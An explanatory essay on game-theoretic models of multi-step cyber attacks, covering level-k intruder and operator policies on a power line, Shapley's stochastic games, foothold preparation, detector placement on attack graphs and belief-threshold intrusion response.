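They gave the level-0 intruder a rule called drift-and-strike. Each minute, he does the following:

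1. He works out how far from 1 he could push V2 right now by choosing any available setting of q3.
2. If the answer is more than 0.07, he jumps to that setting. This is the strike.
3. Otherwise he drifts, moving q3 one setting up if V2 is below 1 and one setting down if it isn't.

The intruder can do this calculation without seeing V1, because a new setting q simply changes V2 by 0.03(q − q3).

The drift matters because the operator reacts to it. Take a load of 1.4, generation of 1 and a limit of 1 on q3. When q3 is 0, the level-0 operator settles at V1 = 1.02. A jump to q3 = −1 from there would give V2 = 0.957, which is within the normal range and earns nothing. The same jump gives 0.937 from V1 = 1.00 and 0.917 from V1 = 0.98. So the intruder wants the operator to lower V1, and a slow rise in q3 gets him to do it. If the load stays at 1.4 and both players react to the previous minute's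 readings, the attack runs as follows:

| Minute | q3 | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.987 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.977 |
| 6 | −1.0 | 0.98 | 0.917 |
| 7 | −1.0 | 1.00 | 0.937 |
| 8 | −0.8 | 1.02 | 0.963 |

The intruder earns 1 in each of minutes 6 and 7, because the operator needs two taps after a strike from V1 = 0.98. A strike from V1 = 1.00 would have earned a reward for only one minute, since a single tap lifts V2 from 0.937 to 0.957. The rule also forbids that strike, because its deviation of 0.063 is below the 0.07 threshold. At this threshold, the intruder can strike only after the operator has lowered V1 to 0.98.

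The operator can't detect any of this from its memory number. Each step of the drift raises V3 by 0.012, but a tap down lowers it by 0.02, so V3 still falls when V1 does, and the taps in minutes 2 and 5 look normal. The operator doesn't tap in minute 6, so the strike adds nothing to the number. The taps up in minutes 7 and 8 also look normal.

Level 0 is supposed to involve no strategic thinking. Drift-and-strike doesn't quite fit that description, because it works only if the operator follows the drift, and the modellers knew he would when they wrote the rule. The level-0 simulations therefore show how well a multi-step attack works once the modellers have supplied it, but they can't show that an intruder would come up with one.

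The choice of level 0 also affects every higher level, as Albaba and Yildiz note. Other models define level 0 differently. In *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2025), the level-0 defender chooses at random what to monitor. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, use a level-0 attacker that learns from its own payoffs but has no model of the defender, so the modeller doesn't have to write an attack by hand. *CyGym* (2025) lists having to do so as a drawback of another model with several levels of attacker. Lee and colleagues hoped to replace their own handwritten rules with something more principled.

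### What the learned policies did

Lee and colleagues ran each pairing for 100 steps and averaged the rewards over 50 runs. With both players at level 0, the intruder failed when his limit was below 0.8. He drifted to the end of his range and stayed there because no strike reached the threshold. Between 0.8 and 1.4 he succeeded with downward strikes, though he sometimes got stuck with V2 close to 1, unable to settle on a direction for the drift. At 1.6 and above, he could strike in both directions. After a downward strike, the operator raised V1 so far that an upward strike became possible, and the voltages oscillated almost periodically.

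The level-1 operator learned to stop following the intruder's drift. When the intruder's limit was between 0.8 and 1.4, he held V1 at 1.02 and did far better against drift-and-strike than the level-0 operator had. In the worked example, V2 reaches 1 at that voltage when q3 is about 0.43. The intruder drifts up to 0.6, finds V2 above 1, drifts back to 0.4 and then up again, and never gets within reach of a strike. With q3 at 0.4, the operator loses about 0.67 a minute by staying at 1.02, against 0.35 at 1.00, but both are far smaller than the losses of about 5.5 and 3.2 in minutes 6 and 7 of the table. Against stronger intruders, with limits of 1.6 or more, the learned policy was harder to interpret. The operator sometimes moved V1 in a direction that hurt him immediately, apparently to interrupt the drift halfway and reverse it.

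The level-1 intruder, trained against the level-0 operator, dropped the slow drift and swung q3 from one end of its range to the other, which exploits the operator's one-minute delay. Suppose the limit is 0.7, where drift-and-strike had earned nothing. A full swing alone moves V2 by only 0.042. When q3 is at +0.7 and V1 is at 1.02, the voltages are high, so the operator taps down to 1.00. In the same minute the intruder swings to −0.7, and V2 drops to 0.946. The operator responds to the low voltages by tapping back up to 1.02, just as the intruder swings back to +0.7. Each tap arrives a minute late and widens the swing by 0.02, and V2 is out of range every other minute.

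The intruder also learned to maintain this rhythm. When random changes in load put the operator out of step, he held back a swing until the two were moving together again. When V1 was alternating between two levels that were too high for him to benefit from the swings, he waited until the operator had tapped down twice in a row. These delays are better evidence for multi-step attacks than drift-and-strike is, because nobody wrote them into the policy. They bring no immediate benefit, but they move V1 to a level where later swings benefit him. However, the intruder learned them against an operator who never stops adjusting the taps in response to the voltage.

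How the operator responds to the swings greatly affects the operator's loss. The next table compares three ways of setting V1 against an intruder who alternates between q3 = +1.2 and −1.2, with the load at 1.4 and generation at 1. The last column is the operator's average loss per minute.

| Operator's V1 | V2 at q3 = +1.2 | V2 at q3 = −1.2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In step with q3: 1.02, then 1.00 | 1.023 | 0.931 | 3.8 |
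| Steady at 1.02 | 1.023 | 0.951 | 2.8 |
| Out of step: 1.00, then 1.02 | 1.003 | 0.951 | 2.0 |

A level-0 operator is drawn into the first pattern. The level-1 operator, who had trained only against drift-and-strike, mostly ignored the swings, as in the second pattern. That kept V2 within bounds most of the time and reduced the intruder's reward when the limits were mid-range. The operator's own average reward was hardly better, if at all, than a level-0 operator's against the same intruder, because V3 still swung well outside its bounds. This greatly reduces his reward but doesn't matter to the intruder. The improvement in the simulation was therefore smaller than the step from 3.8 to 2.8 in this simplified example.

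The level-2 operator trained against the swinging intruder and found the third pattern. The operator made few taps when the intruder was weak. When the intruder was stronger, the operator anticipated the swings and moved V1 the opposite way, partly cancelling them. He did better than the level-1 operator at every limit, and the intruder did clearly worse.

The level-2 intruder did not visibly outperform the level-1 intruder against any of the three operators. Lee and colleagues suggest that the intruder's performance may be close to a fixed point, where further levels would bring no improvement. They stopped at level 2, so this is a guess. The level-2 intruder had also trained against a level-1 operator who barely responds to swings, so it had little chance to learn how to exploit an operator who responds out of step.

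Each policy did best against the opponent it had been trained to face. Research on driving shows how much worse a policy can do against others. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) trained level-k drivers to merge onto a motorway. Their level-1 driver had a collision rate of 1.5% among level-0 drivers, 20.7% among other level-1 drivers and 37.1% in traffic that mixed all levels. They then trained a driver to choose among the level-1, level-2 and level-3 policies at every step, and its collision rate in mixed traffic was 1.5%. Lee and colleagues had a similar idea for longer encounters, in which players would update their beliefs about the opponent's level-0 behaviour as they observed his actions.

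### An operator who isn't sure that anyone is there

In the 2012 game, the operator knows that an intruder is waiting to strike, so caution is easy to justify. Backhaus and colleagues removed that certainty by making an intruder present only with probability p.

They trained one level-1 operator at p = 0, who never met an intruder, and another at p = 0.5. They then tested both in a run with no intruder for the first 50 minutes and a drift-and-strike intruder after that. The two operators behaved similarly until minute 50, but then the first followed the drifts and suffered the strikes. The second kept V1 roughly steady and V2 within its normal range, and V3 was out of range for much shorter periods than under the first operator.

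The second operator's caution seems to have done almost no harm while the line was safe, partly because the load in this run varied only between 1.35 and 1.4. That moves V2 by about 0.002, or a ninth of a notch, so the operator has hardly any reason to tap when there is no intruder. Ignoring slow drifts would do more harm on a line where demand rises and falls a lot over the day.

It is also unclear how much the memory number helped. An operator who leaves V1 alone gets no new evidence from it, so he may have succeeded without detecting an intruder, by following a policy that is safe whether or not one exists. Backhaus and colleagues didn't train an operator without the number for comparison.

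Backhaus and colleagues tested how the result depends on p, the probability that a training run contains an intruder. They trained seven operators at values of p from 0.01 to 1 and tested each one at all seven values. Operators trained below 0.10 did poorly, even when the intruder was just as rare as in their training. Backhaus and colleagues attributed this to a lack of practice. At p = 0.01, only about 10 in every 1,000 training runs contain an intruder, so some dangerous situations come up once or never, and the program's estimates for them are worthless. They replaced the learned moves in those situations with the level-0 operator's, but the policies still did poorly. Performance levelled off from 0.20 upward, and they used 0.20 for all later training.

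The training odds therefore aren't the operator's actual estimate of the danger. An operator trained at 0.20 prepares for attacks twenty times as common as the 1% assumed in the rest of the paper. The flat results above 0.20 suggest that training at even higher odds does little harm on this line, though the load here again gives him little reason to tap.

### Was the generator worth having?

Backhaus and colleagues wanted the model to help engineers design power lines, and used it to study how large a generator should be. A larger generator supplies more energy but also gives an intruder a larger range for q3. They trained a level-1 operator for each of many combinations of load and generator size, and calculated the operator's average reward with a 1% chance of an attack. The reward fell steeply once the generator's capacity passed 1.5 or the maximum load passed 1.9. Below a capacity of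 1.5, it fell roughly linearly, by about 0.006 per minute for each extra megawatt.

To convert this into money, they counted a loss of 1 as one power-quality event, a voltage disturbance that can upset sensitive equipment. A single voltage at exactly 0.95 or 1.05 produces a loss of 1. They took the cost of an event to be $300 per sensitive customer, a figure from an earlier study of power interruptions, and assumed one such customer on the line. An extra megawatt then costs 0.006 × 60 × $300 = $108 an hour but supplies only $80 worth of energy, so the extra capacity costs more than it is worth. It would break even if an event cost about $222.

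The conversion from reward to dollars is the weakest part of this estimate. It counts the full cost of an event again for every minute that a deviation lasts, and it assigns a cost to small deviations that harm nobody. In the first row of the drift-and-strike table, before the attack has begun, V2 is 0.987 and V3 is 1.017. The operator's loss is about 0.18, which the conversion would price at $55 for that minute. The comparison with $80 includes only the part of the loss that grows with the generator, but some of that part may also come from deviations too small to matter.

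Backhaus and colleagues report results only for a level-1 operator against the level-0 intruder, who uses drift-and-strike, citing lack of space and their interest in design. The operator has therefore trained against exactly the attack he faces. In 2012, the level-1 intruder earned more than the drift-and-strike intruder against the same level of operator and left the operator worse off, so an intruder who had also trained could make the generator's extra capacity cost more than $108.

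## When does an attack over many steps gain more than a series of single attacks?

The trained intruder on the power line sometimes held back a swing so that later swings would gain more. Such a delay benefits the attacker when it raises his expected future payoff by more than he gives up now. To check this, a modeller needs the expected future payoff from each state of the system, which Lloyd Shapley showed how to calculate in 1953.

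### Shapley's stochastic game

Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the standard model of a system that changes in response to the players' moves. Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. The model has one payoff table for each state. The game theorist Raghavan explains that the players play the table for the current state, one pays the other the amount in the cell their moves select, and those moves also set the odds of which table comes next. Both players know all the tables and odds and can see the current state.

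Let g(s, a, d) be the attacker's payoff in state s when he plays a and the defender plays d. Let q(s′ | s, a, d) be the probability that s′ is the next state, and δ the discount factor. The value v(s) of starting in state s then satisfies

v(s) = val [ g(s, a, d) + δ · Σ q(s′ | s, a, d) · v(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. For each pair of moves, the bracket holds this step's payoff plus the discounted continuation value. The brackets together make up an ordinary payoff table, and "val" is the value of that one-shot game. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, describes this as reducing the future to a list of payoffs, one for each state.

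The unknown v appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer usually guesses a value for every state, solves the one-shot games, and repeats with their values as the next guess. Any error in the guess enters the tables multiplied by δ, so with δ = 0.9 each pass cuts the largest error by at least a tenth. If the first guess is 0 for every state, the n-th pass gives the value of a game with n steps. The best odds in that game depend on the state and the number of steps left, while in the endless discounted game the state alone is enough, as *Limit value in stochastic games* sets out.

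According to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, Shapley originally assumed that play ends at some point with probability 1. This assumption fits the reading of δ as the chance of another step. He also assumed a zero-sum game between two players. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with extending the model to more players and to payoffs that don't sum to zero. Each player then has their own continuation values.

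The two-target game in which a break-in at B wins a key to A shows the equation at work. Suppose that the guard notices when the key is missing, so that both players see the state, and that δ is 0.9. With the key, the attacker takes 2 every night, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Without it, the game has an unknown value v and this table:

| | Attacker hits A | Attacker hits B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 0.9v | 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 |
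| Defender guards B | 2 + 0.9v | 0.9v |

If the guard stands at A with probability p, the attacker expects 0.9v + 2(1 − p) from hitting A and 0.9v + p(19 − 0.9v) from hitting B. Both must equal v, which gives v ≈ 14.8 and p ≈ 0.26. The guard should therefore spend about three nights in four at B, whereas if he followed the one-shot odds he would spend two nights in three at A. The repeated calculation approaches this answer gradually, with the probability of guarding A falling from 0.67 with one night left to 0.48 with two and 0.41 with three.

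Against this guard, an attack on B earns 0.26 that night, while an attack on A earns 1.48. The attacker makes up the 1.22 difference in continuation value, because the attack on B has a 26% chance of raising his expected payoff from 14.8 to 20.

How much the attacker gains by planning ahead depends on the guard. If the guard keeps to the one-shot odds, hitting A every night is worth 6.7 and hitting B until the key turns up is worth 18.1. If the guard uses the odds from Shapley's equation, both plans are worth 14.8, so a myopic attacker who always hits A does as well as one who plans ahead. But the guard then has to leave A open on most nights. An attacker who could not get a key would expect only 6.7.

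### When one preparation pays

The trade-off is easier to see when the defender's behaviour is fixed. Only the attacker then makes decisions, so the stochastic game becomes a Markov decision process, its one-player version.

Suppose a system is either clean or contains a foothold, such as a stolen password or a hidden program. In each step, the attacker either strikes or prepares. A strike gains the attacker 1 if the system is clean and 5 if it contains a foothold, and leaves the system clean. Preparing gains nothing in that step but creates a foothold, unless the defender cleans the system in the same step, which happens with probability c. The discount factor is 0.9.

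An attacker who always strikes earns 1 per step, worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If he prepares once and then always strikes, he expects

0.9 × [(1 − c)(5 + 0.9 × 10) + c × 10] = 12.6 − 3.6c

An attacker who prepares every time he finds the system clean expects 4.5(1 − c)/(0.19 − 0.09c). This is more than 10 when c is below about 0.72.

| Chance of cleaning, c | Always strike | Prepare once, then always strike | Prepare whenever the system is clean |
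|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12.6 | 23.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| 0.72 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.4 | 4.1 |

A simple rule lies behind these numbers. Compare two strikes in a row with one preparation followed by one strike. Both leave the system clean after two steps, so only the payoffs within those steps matter. Preparing gives up 1 now. If the foothold survives, the next strike pays R instead of 1, where R is 5 in this example. Preparing therefore pays when

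δ(1 − c)(R − 1) > 1

The discount factor δ and the chance that a foothold survives affect this decision only through their product, so a defender who removes half of all footholds changes it exactly as much as halving δ to 0.45 would. The defender can also deter preparation by making a foothold less useful, since at R = 2 no attacker with δ below 1 would prepare.

### Testing a plan one change at a time

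The third and fourth columns of the table cross 10 at the same value of c because of the one-shot deviation principle. If the opponent's policy is fixed, a player's policy is the best possible from every state if and only if he can't gain in any state by changing his move once and then returning to the policy. Testing one preparation in each state is therefore enough to find out whether always striking is optimal. The test doesn't show how much the best plan would gain. At c = 0.5, a single preparation adds 0.8 and repeated preparation adds 5.5.

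The proof works backwards from the assumption that some other plan beats the current policy. Discounting makes very distant payoffs too small to account for the whole advantage, so a plan that departs from the policy a finite number of times must also beat it. After the last departure in that plan, the player follows the policy, so that departure is a single change. If it isn't profitable by itself, the player can drop it without loss, and the departure before it becomes the last. If the player could drop every departure this way, the plan would not beat the policy, so at least one departure must be profitable by itself.

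This argument holds only if payoffs are bounded and discounted or the game has a fixed last step. It fails for the player who earns 1 only if he chooses B forever. A player must also be able to tell the states apart, because otherwise he can't change his move in just one of them. In a game with several strategic players, the test applies to each in turn. The test has to cover every state, including those the current policy never reaches.

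That last requirement is easy to overlook. In a variant of the example, the attacker must prepare twice before a strike gains more. A strike gains 1 in a clean system or from the first foothold, and 10 from the second. The defender never cleans, and preparing again from the second foothold has no effect. Always striking, starting in a clean system, is still worth 10.

| State | Always strike | Prepare once, then always strike |
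|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| First foothold | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 |
| Second foothold | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 |

An attacker who always strikes gets a total of 10, and preparing once in a clean system lowers this to 9. Changing his action is profitable in the first foothold, but he never enters that state if he always strikes. If he prepares twice, strikes and repeats the cycle, his total is 0.81 × 10/(1 − 0.729) ≈ 29.9, almost three times as much as always striking.

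An analyst studying records of past attacks on this system would see only clean systems and strikes worth 1. If she tested one change to those attacks, she would find that the attacker gained 9 instead of 10, and might conclude that preparation doesn't help the attacker. She has to ask what an attacker could do from the first foothold, even if no attacker has ever reached it. One way to find out is to start a security exercise inside the network instead of at its edge.

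Learning programs can make the same mistake. Suppose a program currently rates striking higher but has a one-in-ten chance at each step of picking one of the two moves at random. It then prepares once in 20 steps, and prepares twice in a row from a clean system only once in 400 tries. For a plan with five preparations, the odds are one in 3.2 million. Until the program has tried preparing from the first foothold often enough, it correctly estimates that preparing in a clean system loses 1, so it has no reason to choose that move. If it also makes fewer random moves as training goes on, as in Lee and colleagues' simulations, it may never find the plan. A learned policy that only strikes is therefore weak evidence that preparation isn't worthwhile. Starting some of the training runs from a foothold helps a lot, because a single random preparation then reveals the gain. Backhaus and colleagues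 had a related problem when intruders were rare in training.

### How published models divide an intrusion into steps

An advanced persistent threat is an intruder who picks a specific target, learns about its defences and stays hidden for a long time. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) models each phase of such an intrusion as a step in a game: reconnaissance, first break-in, gaining more privileges, moving through the network, and the final mission. The state at phase k + 1 depends on the state and both players' moves at phase k. Each phase can have its own moves and payoffs, whereas the grid model repeats the same one-minute step 100 times.

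The defender in this model doesn't know whether a user is an intruder or a legitimate employee, and her precautions hinder the employee's work. The user doesn't know how capable the defender is. Huang and Zhu apply the model to the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The intruder enters through phishing emails, gains privileges on the network, and then falsifies sensor readings to make the plant run less efficiently without setting off an alarm. Huang and Zhu conclude that defence in the final phase usually comes too late against a well-prepared attacker, and that the defender should act in the cyber phases, before the attack reaches the physical plant.

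The example with two footholds supports part of this advice, because once the attacker holds the second foothold, the next strike gains the attacker 10 and the defender has nothing left to clean. But acting as early as possible isn't always best. Suppose cleaning during either preparation returns the system to its clean state. If the defender can clean only during the first preparation, she must succeed with probability 0.84 to make the plan unprofitable. If she can clean only during the second, 0.74 is enough, because the attacker has already spent more time. If she cleans during both, she needs only 0.56 each time.

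A different model also favours late detection. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) uses an attack graph, in which nodes are weaknesses or compromised parts of a system and arrows are the exploits that lead from one to the next. The attacker earns 1 for reaching a target and nothing for earlier steps. The state records the attacker's node and the number of steps taken. The defender places a limited number of detectors, leaves, and returns after a random time, during which the attacker moves.

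In the experiments, the attacker moves twice per unit of time on average and the defender returns once, so the attacker has a 2/3 chance of moving again before the defender returns. If he meets no detector, a route of L steps succeeds with probability (2/3)^L, which is 44% for two steps and 13% for five. The 2/3 works like a discount factor. A defender who returns more often lowers it, which makes long attacks less attractive even if she finds nothing.

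Kouam and Rass tested their detector placements on graphs of two industrial robots and of Unguard, a deliberately insecure web application. They compared them with random placement and with a rule of thumb that guards the shortest path. With five detectors, the attacker's chances of success on two of the graphs were:

| Graph | Nodes and arrows | Best placement | Shortest-path rule |
|---|---|---|---|
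| MiR100, a mobile factory robot | 16 and 24 | 0.025 | 0.167 |
| Unguard | 33 and 57 | 0.09 | 0.275 |

The shortest-path rule does badly on Unguard because the attacker takes a parallel route. The best placement covers parts that several routes share, such as a database that lies on two otherwise separate lines of attack. On all three graphs, the best positions tended to be close to the targets. This differs from Huang and Zhu's advice partly because Kouam and Rass assume that detectors catch every attack that passes them. Their defender also treats the attacker as equally likely to start from any node, so many attacks would never pass a detector near the entrance.

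The model measures the attacker's chance of reaching a target before the defender next returns, so a route he has half finished by then counts for nothing. This is a limitation for long attacks, because his hidden access may survive the defender's return and a detector sets him back by only one node. The model therefore includes the continuation value within a round but not between rounds. The defender allows for earlier progress by assuming that the attacker may start anywhere, but the attacker can't plan to carry progress into the next round.

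An early attack can also help a later one by drawing the defender away. De Nittis and Gatti (2018), in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, study a single patrol that moves along a street map and an attacker who watches it. The attacker can use one team to draw the patrol away from valuable targets and a second team to strike them. The first attack changes the part of the state that records the patrol's position, much as the drift on the power line changed the operator's voltage setting. The defender needs to know how many teams are left, and De Nittis and Gatti show that misjudging the number by just one can make her result worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

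### Looking ahead and reasoning about the opponent

How deeply a player reasons about his opponent (his level k) doesn't determine how far ahead he plans. Lee and colleagues' level-1 intruder assumed a simple, myopic operator but planned for rewards many minutes away. A level-2 player with a discount factor of 0 would model his opponent in more detail but never prepare for later steps. In the foothold example, the attacker needs to know only c, not why the defender cleans.

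Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025), in *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the value of looking ahead. Their network has three servers, and the game's eight states record which of them the attacker has compromised. At each step, the attacker attacks one server or waits, and the defender protects one or does nothing. The servers support each other, so losing one can make another easier to take. An attack on an undefended server succeeds with a probability that ranges from 0.4 with full support to 0.7 with none. Defending the server lowers these figures to 0.2 and 0.5.

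Arslantas and colleagues compared a far-sighted attacker, with a discount factor of 0.95, to a myopic one. The defender uses Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA, and treats the attacker as part of the environment. Both attackers know the game, the learning rule and the defender's current estimates. Averaged over 50 trials of 2,000 episodes each, the far-sighted attacker earned more, even when he estimated future values with a very simple model. A larger neural network improved his results further.

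Both attackers knew the same things about the defender, so the difference must come from looking ahead. But the far-sighted attacker could plan for changes in both the servers and the defender's estimates. Arslantas and colleagues don't measure these two effects separately, so the result doesn't show how much that attacker would gain against a defender who had stopped learning.

Kouam and Rass instead vary how much the attacker knows about the detectors. All their attackers plan the whole route. One sees every detector. A second has no information and considers all placements equally likely. A third has beliefs that the defender has shaped, for instance by leaking misleading details. On the MiR100 graph, the best placement and the attacker's chances were the same in all three cases. Most routes there pass through a few nodes, so knowing where the detectors are doesn't give the attacker a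 better route. On Unguard, which has many parallel routes, the best placements differed.

A small example in the same paper shows how much knowledge can matter. Two short routes, through B and C, each succeed with probability 0.80 if no detector is in the way, and a longer route succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender has one detector. An attacker who can see it takes whichever short route is unguarded and succeeds with probability 0.80. An attacker who plans just as far ahead but wrongly suspects that C is the more dangerous node goes through B, where the detector stops him every time.

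### When a one-shot game is enough

Shapley's equation also shows when a modeller can ignore the future. If the players' moves don't affect the odds of the next state, the continuation value adds the same amount to every cell of the current table, as it did over the ten nights without a key. In a zero-sum game where both players see the state, each can then play every step as a separate game, even if the system changes from step to step. For example, demand for power may rise in the evening, but an attacker who can't influence demand has no reason to change earlier moves to prepare for it.

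Information complicates this. Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi (2020), in *Bayesian Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Persistent State, with Application to Security Games*, study endless repeated games with a hidden fact, such as where an army has stored its supplies. They make four main assumptions:

- the hidden fact never changes
- only one player knows it
- the game is zero-sum and has two players
- both players care about their long-run average payoff

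The players also see each other's moves after each round but not the payoffs, because an attacker who saw what each raid earned would soon work out the secret. Conitzer and colleagues prove that under these conditions the repeated game has the same value as a certain one-shot game.

That one-shot game differs from a single round of the stage game. In the example, the defender places two identical treasures in three locations and can guard one location per round. The attacker earns 1 by hitting an unguarded treasure. In a single round, the defender places the treasures at random and guards either of them with equal probability. Any location then holds an unguarded treasure with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so the attacker's expected payoff is 1/3.

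If the defender repeated this plan with the treasures fixed in place, the attacker would soon notice that the guard never visits the third location. He would know where both treasures were and earn 1/2 per round. The defender does better with a guarding routine that reveals nothing. She always puts one treasure at the first location. The other goes to the second location with probability 0.618 and otherwise to the third. Whatever the placement, she guards the first location with probability 0.618 and the second with probability 0.382, and never guards the third. Every target then gives the attacker 0.382 per round:

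- first location: 1 − 0.618 = 0.382
- second location: 0.618 × 0.618 = 0.382
- third location: 0.382

The equivalent one-shot game splits the defender into two teammates with the same payoff. One places the treasures and the other guards them, without coordinating their random choices. A modeller who used the original stage game instead would underestimate the attacker's payoff by about an eighth. If chance hides the treasures instead of the defender, the equivalent one-shot game includes an adviser who knows where they are and makes a public announcement before the players move. Neither reduction covers the foothold example, because the attacker changes the state there. A reduction also doesn't always make the game easy to solve. Conitzer and colleagues prove that computing the value of the version with chance is NP-hard even when all treasures, locations and guards are alike, so no known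 method is fast for all large cases.

Rass, König and Schauer (2022) make a broader argument for one-shot models in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory*. They accept that an attack may change the state of the system, which technically makes the result a stochastic game in Shapley's sense. But they consider that model harder to define and solve, and they prefer a single table in which each cell holds a probability distribution over losses. In their example, six experts rate the risk that remains after each defence as low, medium or high, depending on how far the attacker may already have got. In the solution, the defender applies patches with probability 0.875 and otherwise switches off services. Rass and colleagues argue that their method treats one-shot and repeatable situations the same way, because it chooses the best distribution of losses for each round and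 not the best total over many rounds.

This is practical because the defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wants or exactly how far he has got. Earlier rounds may influence the current outcome, but the method makes the strong assumption that the outcome has the same distribution in every round. Rass and colleagues suggest using the distribution that the process settles into over time, but leave the details to future work.

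In the foothold example, that distribution depends on the attacker's plan. If he always strikes, the defender loses 1 per step. If he prepares whenever the system is clean and c is 0.5, the system contains a foothold a third of the time, and the defender loses 5/3 per step on average. Experts who had seen only attackers who always strike would put the wrong losses in the table. The modeller can fix this by listing "prepare, then strike" as a separate move with its own losses, much as Lee and colleagues' players choose a whole policy at the start. The table is then a one-shot game again, but she has to analyse the multi-step attack before she can fill it in.

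## How much must attackers and defenders remember?

In a zero-sum game, a player never does worse by remembering more, because he can ignore whatever he doesn't need. But a rule that uses the full history must specify a move for every possible history, and the number of histories grows quickly with the length of the game. In the two-target game, the guard's rule needs 349,525 entries for ten nights and about 367 billion for twenty. Most security models therefore have the players remember less than the full history. How much they lose by this depends mainly on whether they can see the system state.

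### When both players see the state

If payoffs are discounted and both players see the state, as in the endless game with the key, neither needs to remember past moves. Those moves affect the future only through the current state, so the players face the same game after any two histories that end in the same state.

If the players know which night is the last, they also need to track the time, because the best odds for choosing each action change as the end approaches. A strategy that depends only on the state and the time is called a Markov strategy.

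### A belief in place of the history

Often only one side sees the state. In a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, one player sees everything, including the other's observations, while the other gets only noisy signals. Karel Horák, Branislav Bošanský and colleagues developed methods for solving these games. In their methods, the uninformed player replaces the history with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The belief takes the place of the state in Shapley's equation. Since each probability can be any number between 0 and 1, a computer can't list every belief. Instead, it keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value at each belief and tightens them for the beliefs that play is likely to reach. In 2020, Petr Tomášek and colleagues used such games to model sequential attacks, in which an attacker learns from the effects of one attack before choosing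 the next.

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) applies the idea to a company network. The game has three states: no intrusion, an intrusion under way, and game over. The attacker decides when to start and when to stop. The defender sees only the alerts from her detection software, which legitimate customers also trigger. She has seven countermeasures and must take them in a fixed order, from revoking user certificates to blocking the gateway, which stops any intruder but also cuts off every customer. She receives a penalty for each step in which she leaves an intrusion alone and for each measure she takes when there is no intrusion, and a reward for acting during an intrusion.

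Her belief is the probability that an intrusion is under way. Suppose it stands at 0.10, and she thinks that an attacker who hasn't started yet does so with probability 0.05 per step. Before she looks at the new alerts, her belief rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145. Then she sees a number of alerts that is four times as likely during an intrusion as without one. Bayes' rule gives

(0.145 × 4)/(0.145 × 4 + 0.855) ≈ 0.40

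A second reading of the same kind raises her belief to 0.75. She can now delete both readings, because the 0.75 contains all their information about the present state. However, the 0.05 is an assumption about the attacker's strategy, so her belief will be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

Hammar and Stadler proved that against any fixed attacker strategy, the defender has a best response based on thresholds. She takes the next measure when her belief that an intrusion is under way reaches a threshold. The threshold never falls as she uses up her measures, so blocking the gateway takes at least as much suspicion as any earlier measure. The proof assumes that more alerts point more strongly to an intrusion, and nearly all of some 72 million comparisons in the measured alert data fit this assumption. The attacker also has a best response based on thresholds, provided the defender becomes more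 likely to act as her belief rises. He starts the intrusion when she is unlikely to act and stops when she is likely to.

This doesn't mean that the defender should keep to one threshold. The attacker in this model sees the alerts and can calculate her belief, so he could break off in the very step in which she was about to act. The researchers' program learned a mixed equilibrium, in which the defender's probability of acting rises with her belief. The abstract of the January 2023 version attributes thresholds to "optimal strategies", but *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Response Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2025) attributes them to best responses, which is what the theorem supports.

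The thresholds also make the computation manageable, because the program has to find only seven numbers for the defender and fourteen for the attacker. Hammar and Stadler built a working copy of a network with 31 devices, recorded its alerts over 23,000 steps of 30 seconds, and let the two sides train against each other in simulation. They then tested the strategies on the copy:

| Defender's rule | Average length of an intrusion, in steps |
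|---|---|
| Learned strategy | 2 |
| Act when the Snort detection software has dropped 100 packets | 3 |
| Act at any alert | close to 0 |

The last rule looks best only because it usually triggers every countermeasure before an intruder arrives, which also shuts out customers. The Snort rule blocked slightly less customer traffic than the learned strategy. Both fixed rules did worse as the attacker adapted to them. The defender's position was weakest when her belief was about 0.25, which is high enough to worry her but too low to justify acting.

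The attacker in these tests chooses only his timing. Once inside, he runs commands drawn at random from a list of scans, password attacks and exploits, so the results don't show how well a belief threshold would work against someone who plans his route. He can also read all of the defender's alerts, which makes him more dangerous than most real intruders, so the learned strategy errs toward caution.

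### When neither player sees everything

Assuming that the attacker reads the alerts also simplifies the mathematics, because he then knows the defender's belief about the state. Without that assumption, he needs probabilities over the beliefs she might hold, since the best time to start his attack depends on her belief. How she interprets a quiet hour depends on whether he thinks she is suspicious, so she needs probabilities over his probabilities, he needs probabilities over hers, and so on without end. A belief about the state can then no longer replace the history, because players with the same belief about the system can hold different beliefs about each other.

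Lee and colleagues avoid the regress in their grid model by giving each player a small, fixed-form memory and having each assume that the opponent's policy is already set. This loses some accuracy, since the few numbers each player keeps may leave out useful information.

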